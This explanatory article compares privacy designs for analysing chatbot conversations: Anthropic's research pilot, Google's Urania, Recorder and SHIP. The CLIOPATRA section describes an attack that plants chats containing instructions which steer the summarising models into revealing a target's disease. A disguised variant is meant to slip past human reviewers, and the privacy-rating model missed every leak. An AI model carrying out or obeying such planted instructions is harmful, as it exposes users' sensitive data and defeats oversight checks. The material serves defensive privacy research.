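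### Outside researchers and the privacy test

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reported on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: a lab at Stanford University, a lab at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and excluded business customers' data. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and returned only descriptions and counts of groups.

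For the pilot, Anthropic added a fifth layer in which staff read every group description before sharing it. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly because the descriptions explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

The privacy layers prevented anyone from reading the conversations behind a group, so it was difficult to notice when a badly worded question had produced misleading groups. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there failed on the real data. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason. Anthropic also found the reviews slow and expensive, which will make it hard to support many more studies.

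Anthropic then asked specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results. They had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits with the offer of more, the group descriptions, and a threat model describing what an attacker might want and be able to do. They could not identify any user. Their one notable finding was a link between a group and a popular open-source project.

Anthropic's published threat model assumes a capable outsider who knows how the system works and can use public records, social media and the best AI models. It counts four outcomes as harm: linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, exposing a small group, and revealing an organisation's secrets.

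The specialists worked from finished results, so they could not add their own conversations before the system ran. The test is good evidence that outsiders can't identify users from the published descriptions, but it provides little evidence about what an attacker could learn by adding conversations to the data.

### CLIOPATRA: an attack on all the layers at once

*CLIOPATRA* tested that kind of attacker in 2026, using only a local copy of Anthropic's system. The researchers filled the copy with WildChat conversations and added invented medical chats, each from a person with a specified age, sex, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the person's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

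As in the earlier example of fake accounts, the attacker filled out the target's group with planted chats. These chats also contained instructions that steered the system's language models towards revealing the target's details. If the published descriptions didn't clearly match the target, the attacker made no guess.

| Models running the copy | Targets for whom the attacker made a guess | Correct guesses |
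|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

A language model that guessed the disease from the same three facts, without the system's output, was right 22% of the time. The 65% result comes from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Anthropic wrote its instructions for Claude, so the 17% result is closer to Anthropic's real system. Still, if an attacker is always right about one target in six, the privacy layers have failed to protect those people.

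The first layer leaked personal details even without an attack. When the researchers ran only that step with a Claude model, the disease appeared in 49% of the summaries and the person's sex in 53%. A disease in the summary of an unnamed user's chat doesn't identify anyone, but it becomes a serious leak when every other member of the group is fake.

The final check did not help. The researchers asked a model to rate the privacy of the description on Anthropic's scale in 163 cases where the attacker had extracted the disease. The model flagged none of them and gave more than half the top rating. The descriptions contained only common facts such as age and sex, with no names or addresses, and the model could not tell from a description that 49 of the 50 people behind it did not exist.

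The researchers also tried a disguised version, designed to make the descriptions look harmless to a human reviewer. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the open version. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, although the researchers did not test the disguised version with human reviewers.

Anthropic considers the attack impractical, mainly because it samples at random and keeps the dates secret. It adds that the planted chats would have to form a tight group and pass both automated and human review.

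The attack works less often in larger datasets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Each study in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000. Sampling also makes the attack harder. If a study includes one conversation in 100 and requires 50 in a group, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and a particular conversation of the target's would still have a 99% chance of being left out.

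The researchers accept that success falls with scale but reject Anthropic's conclusion. They argue that the pilot creates attackers the threat model doesn't cover, because outside researchers and their acquaintances can know the design of a study in advance. METR's study, for example, compared Claude before and after the release of a new model, so anyone who knew the design could have narrowed down the dates. Anthropic did consider a malicious researcher, but mainly one who might write a harmful question, which its staff would probably notice.

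They also point out that criminals already send AI companies huge numbers of automated conversations, so planting many chats is less far-fetched than it sounds. They think privacy tests should be designed for a stronger attacker than seems most likely today.

Anthropic is probably right that an attack on a particular Claude user would usually fail. Most of the protection comes from random sampling, secret dates and the volume of conversations, and much less comes from the four layers in the original design.

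### Urania: descriptions built from noisy keywords

Urania, a Google system that does a similar job, has a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, set out these steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and a program turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A differentially private method finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
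3. The program adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
5. A language model writes a description from the most common keywords. It never sees a conversation or a summary.

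The last step blocks the route that CLIOPATRA used. Each conversation can add at most one to each of five counts, and the noise hides changes of that size, so the guarantee holds even if a planted instruction misleads the model in step 4.

But the descriptions become much less useful. Tests on a public collection of chatbot conversations measured how many topics from an ordinary version also appeared in Urania's results. The totals below add the privacy budgets for finding groups, measuring their size, counting keywords and choosing the keyword list.

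| Total ε | Topics kept |
|---|---|
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |
| No noise | 91% |

An ε of 17 gives almost no privacy guarantee. An ε of 5 is still weak, but at that level the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because keywords keep them short, but both averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately.

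The guarantee also covers one conversation rather than one person, so it is weaker for frequent users.

CLIOPATRA also tested its attack on a version of Urania. At an ε of 25, the attacker's guesses were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% for the copy of Anthropic's system. The noise sometimes put a disease into a description when nobody in the group had it, so the attacker couldn't trust the result. At an ε of 50, 58% to 100% of the guesses were right. Both settings are far too weak to give a meaningful guarantee, since even an ε of 25 allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by up to a factor of 72 billion. The improvement at 25 therefore comes from how Urania works in practice, and the experiment didn't test the stronger settings that people would want.

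Peter Kairouz of Google co-authored the CLIOPATRA study, Urania and the two other Google designs described below, and he has a professional interest in showing that informal protections fail. But the conversations and Anthropic's instructions are public, so others can repeat the CLIOPATRA experiment, and the study also reports Urania's weaknesses.

With more data, a system can give a strong privacy guarantee and still produce useful results. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026) used Urania in November 2026 to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They described about 800 groups, such as product photographs for online shops and floor plans, with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, that adds up to at most 4.

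Random sampling probably explains much of the low ε. With a 1% sample, for example, an ε of 1.6 becomes about 0.04 against anyone who doesn't know which conversations the program sampled. Tucker-Ray and colleagues still found that the noise prevented precise comparisons of how wordy requests were across categories.

As an extra precaution, they dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if the program applies the rule to the noisy size instead of the true size.

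### Provably private insights on phones

Google's Recorder app turns speech into text on its Pixel phones. To find out what people record, Google uses its provably private insights system:

1. Phones whose owners have turned on a setting to help improve the app encrypt some transcripts and upload them with an access policy.
2. Inside a TEE, a language model with four billion parameters reads one transcript at a time and labels its topic. The program resets the model after each one.
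3. The program uses a random part of the uploads to estimate a sensible cap on how much each upload may contribute.
4. It counts the labels in the other uploads, applies the cap, adds noise and releases the result.

In step 2, the model never reads two people's data together, so an instruction planted in one transcript can affect only that transcript's label. In Anthropic's system, the model that describes a group reads summaries from many users at once, so planted text could affect what it writes about someone else.

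In step 3, the program sets the cap near the 83rd percentile, a level that about 83% of uploads don't exceed. It adds noise to the cap because the exact value could reveal information about one person's upload. In an example from Cheu and colleagues, an attacker mixes the target's upload with 99 fakes, 82 with one label and 17 with two. The target's upload then falls in 83rd place, so the exact cap would be one or two depending on how many labels the target has.

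Google used an ε of 1 for its published example. Lagzdin and Ramage say the guarantee covers each user, but Cheu and colleagues say it covers each upload. The two guarantees are the same only if each phone uploads once in the period.

According to Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a single run of the system can handle only up to roughly 100,000 transcripts on ordinary processors. Models with more than 20 billion parameters will need graphics processors that can work inside the protected environment. Developers learn only the answers to questions they thought to ask the model, and the noise can hide rare topics.

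### SHIP: a synthetic table for a set of questions

Google's newest design requires analysts to say in advance what they want to know. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, give the example of a collection of medical chats and an analyst who asks which symptoms people report and which tests doctors suggest for them. The system, published in October 2026, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the questions and lists the attributes needed to answer them, here symptoms and tests.
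2. For each attribute, the program builds a tree of categories, from broad to specific. It keeps the categories in the data that pass a noisy threshold, and a language model suggests others from general knowledge. A model then assigns each chat to a category.
3. A differentially private program produces a synthetic table, in which no row belongs to a real person but the patterns resemble the original ones.

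Analysts can then use the table as often as they like without adding to the total ε. The guarantee covers one record. The team tested ε values of 1, 5 and 10 by having an AI agent answer factual questions using only each system's output.

| System | Correct at ε = 1 | Correct at ε = 5 | Correct at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP | 63% | 53% | 59% |
| Topic labels, in the style of the Recorder system | 45% | 46% | 45% |
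| Urania | 6% | 7% | 7% |

These results are for WildChat. SHIP did no better with a weaker privacy guarantee, so noise was probably not its main source of error. The categories and the models' judgements matter at least as much as the noise.

The comparison favours SHIP, which was built to answer questions set in advance, whereas Urania is meant for exploring data without a set question. Chen and colleagues also note that the reference answers used trees of the same depth as SHIP's. On another dataset, they asked for the order in which topics came up in each conversation, and the system lost most of the longer sequences because there are so many possible sequences that few are common enough to pass the threshold.

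| System | Formal guarantee | Unit of protection | Main loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | None | None | Researchers can't check groups against the conversations |
| Urania, in tests | ε of 5 to 17 | One conversation | Most topics disappear at the lower values |
| Urania, on Gemini image requests | ε of at most 0.04 | One conversation | Small differences between categories are lost |
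| Recorder | ε of 1 | One upload | Only labels for questions chosen in advance |
| SHIP | ε of 1, 5 or 10 | One record | Long sequences, and questions nobody specified |

### When layers add up

The value of layering depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one private detail in ten and the misses are independent, only one detail in 10,000 gets past all four, but if the layers all miss the same details, one in ten does.

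When leaks are accidental, Anthropic's four layers are partly independent and work more like two. A user might mention a village whose name is also an ordinary word. If Claude misses the name in the first step, it may well miss it in the third and fourth, because the same kind of model is looking for the same kind of clue. The minimum group size works differently, because counting doesn't depend on understanding the text. Few groups will consist only of people from that village, so the minimum will usually remove the detail or leave it hidden among others.

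An attacker who plants chats with Claude can defeat both kinds of layer, because the attacker writes the text that the models read and controls the accounts that the program counts. Sampling at random and keeping the dates secret are better additions than another model that checks for private details, because an attacker can't influence them by sending chats.

Formal protections can share a weakness. In the Recorder system, the TEE both hides the transcripts and runs the program that adds the noise. An operator who extracted the hardware's signing keys, as researchers did in 2025, could read the transcripts and publish exact counts. The 2023 Gboard model that combined secure aggregation with differential privacy was less exposed. Someone who defeated secure aggregation would see individual updates, but the copies of the model on users' phones would still be noisy.

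A designer can test a set of layers by listing what an attacker needs to defeat each one and counting layers that the same ability would defeat as a single layer.

Suppose the hospital group wants to know what its 3,000 staff ask their AI assistant, to improve training. Their questions often mention patients. The group could have a model assign each question to one of 30 fixed topics. It could then count each staff member under at most one topic a month and publish the counts with an ε of 0.25. The average error would be four people per topic, and the total ε for a year would be 3. Someone who typed 49 misleading questions could change only one count by one, and nobody could invent accounts because the group knows who its staff are. The counts would miss problems that didn't fit any topic. To find those, a privacy officer could read a small random sample of questions. The group would log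 each question opened and delete the sample on a set date.
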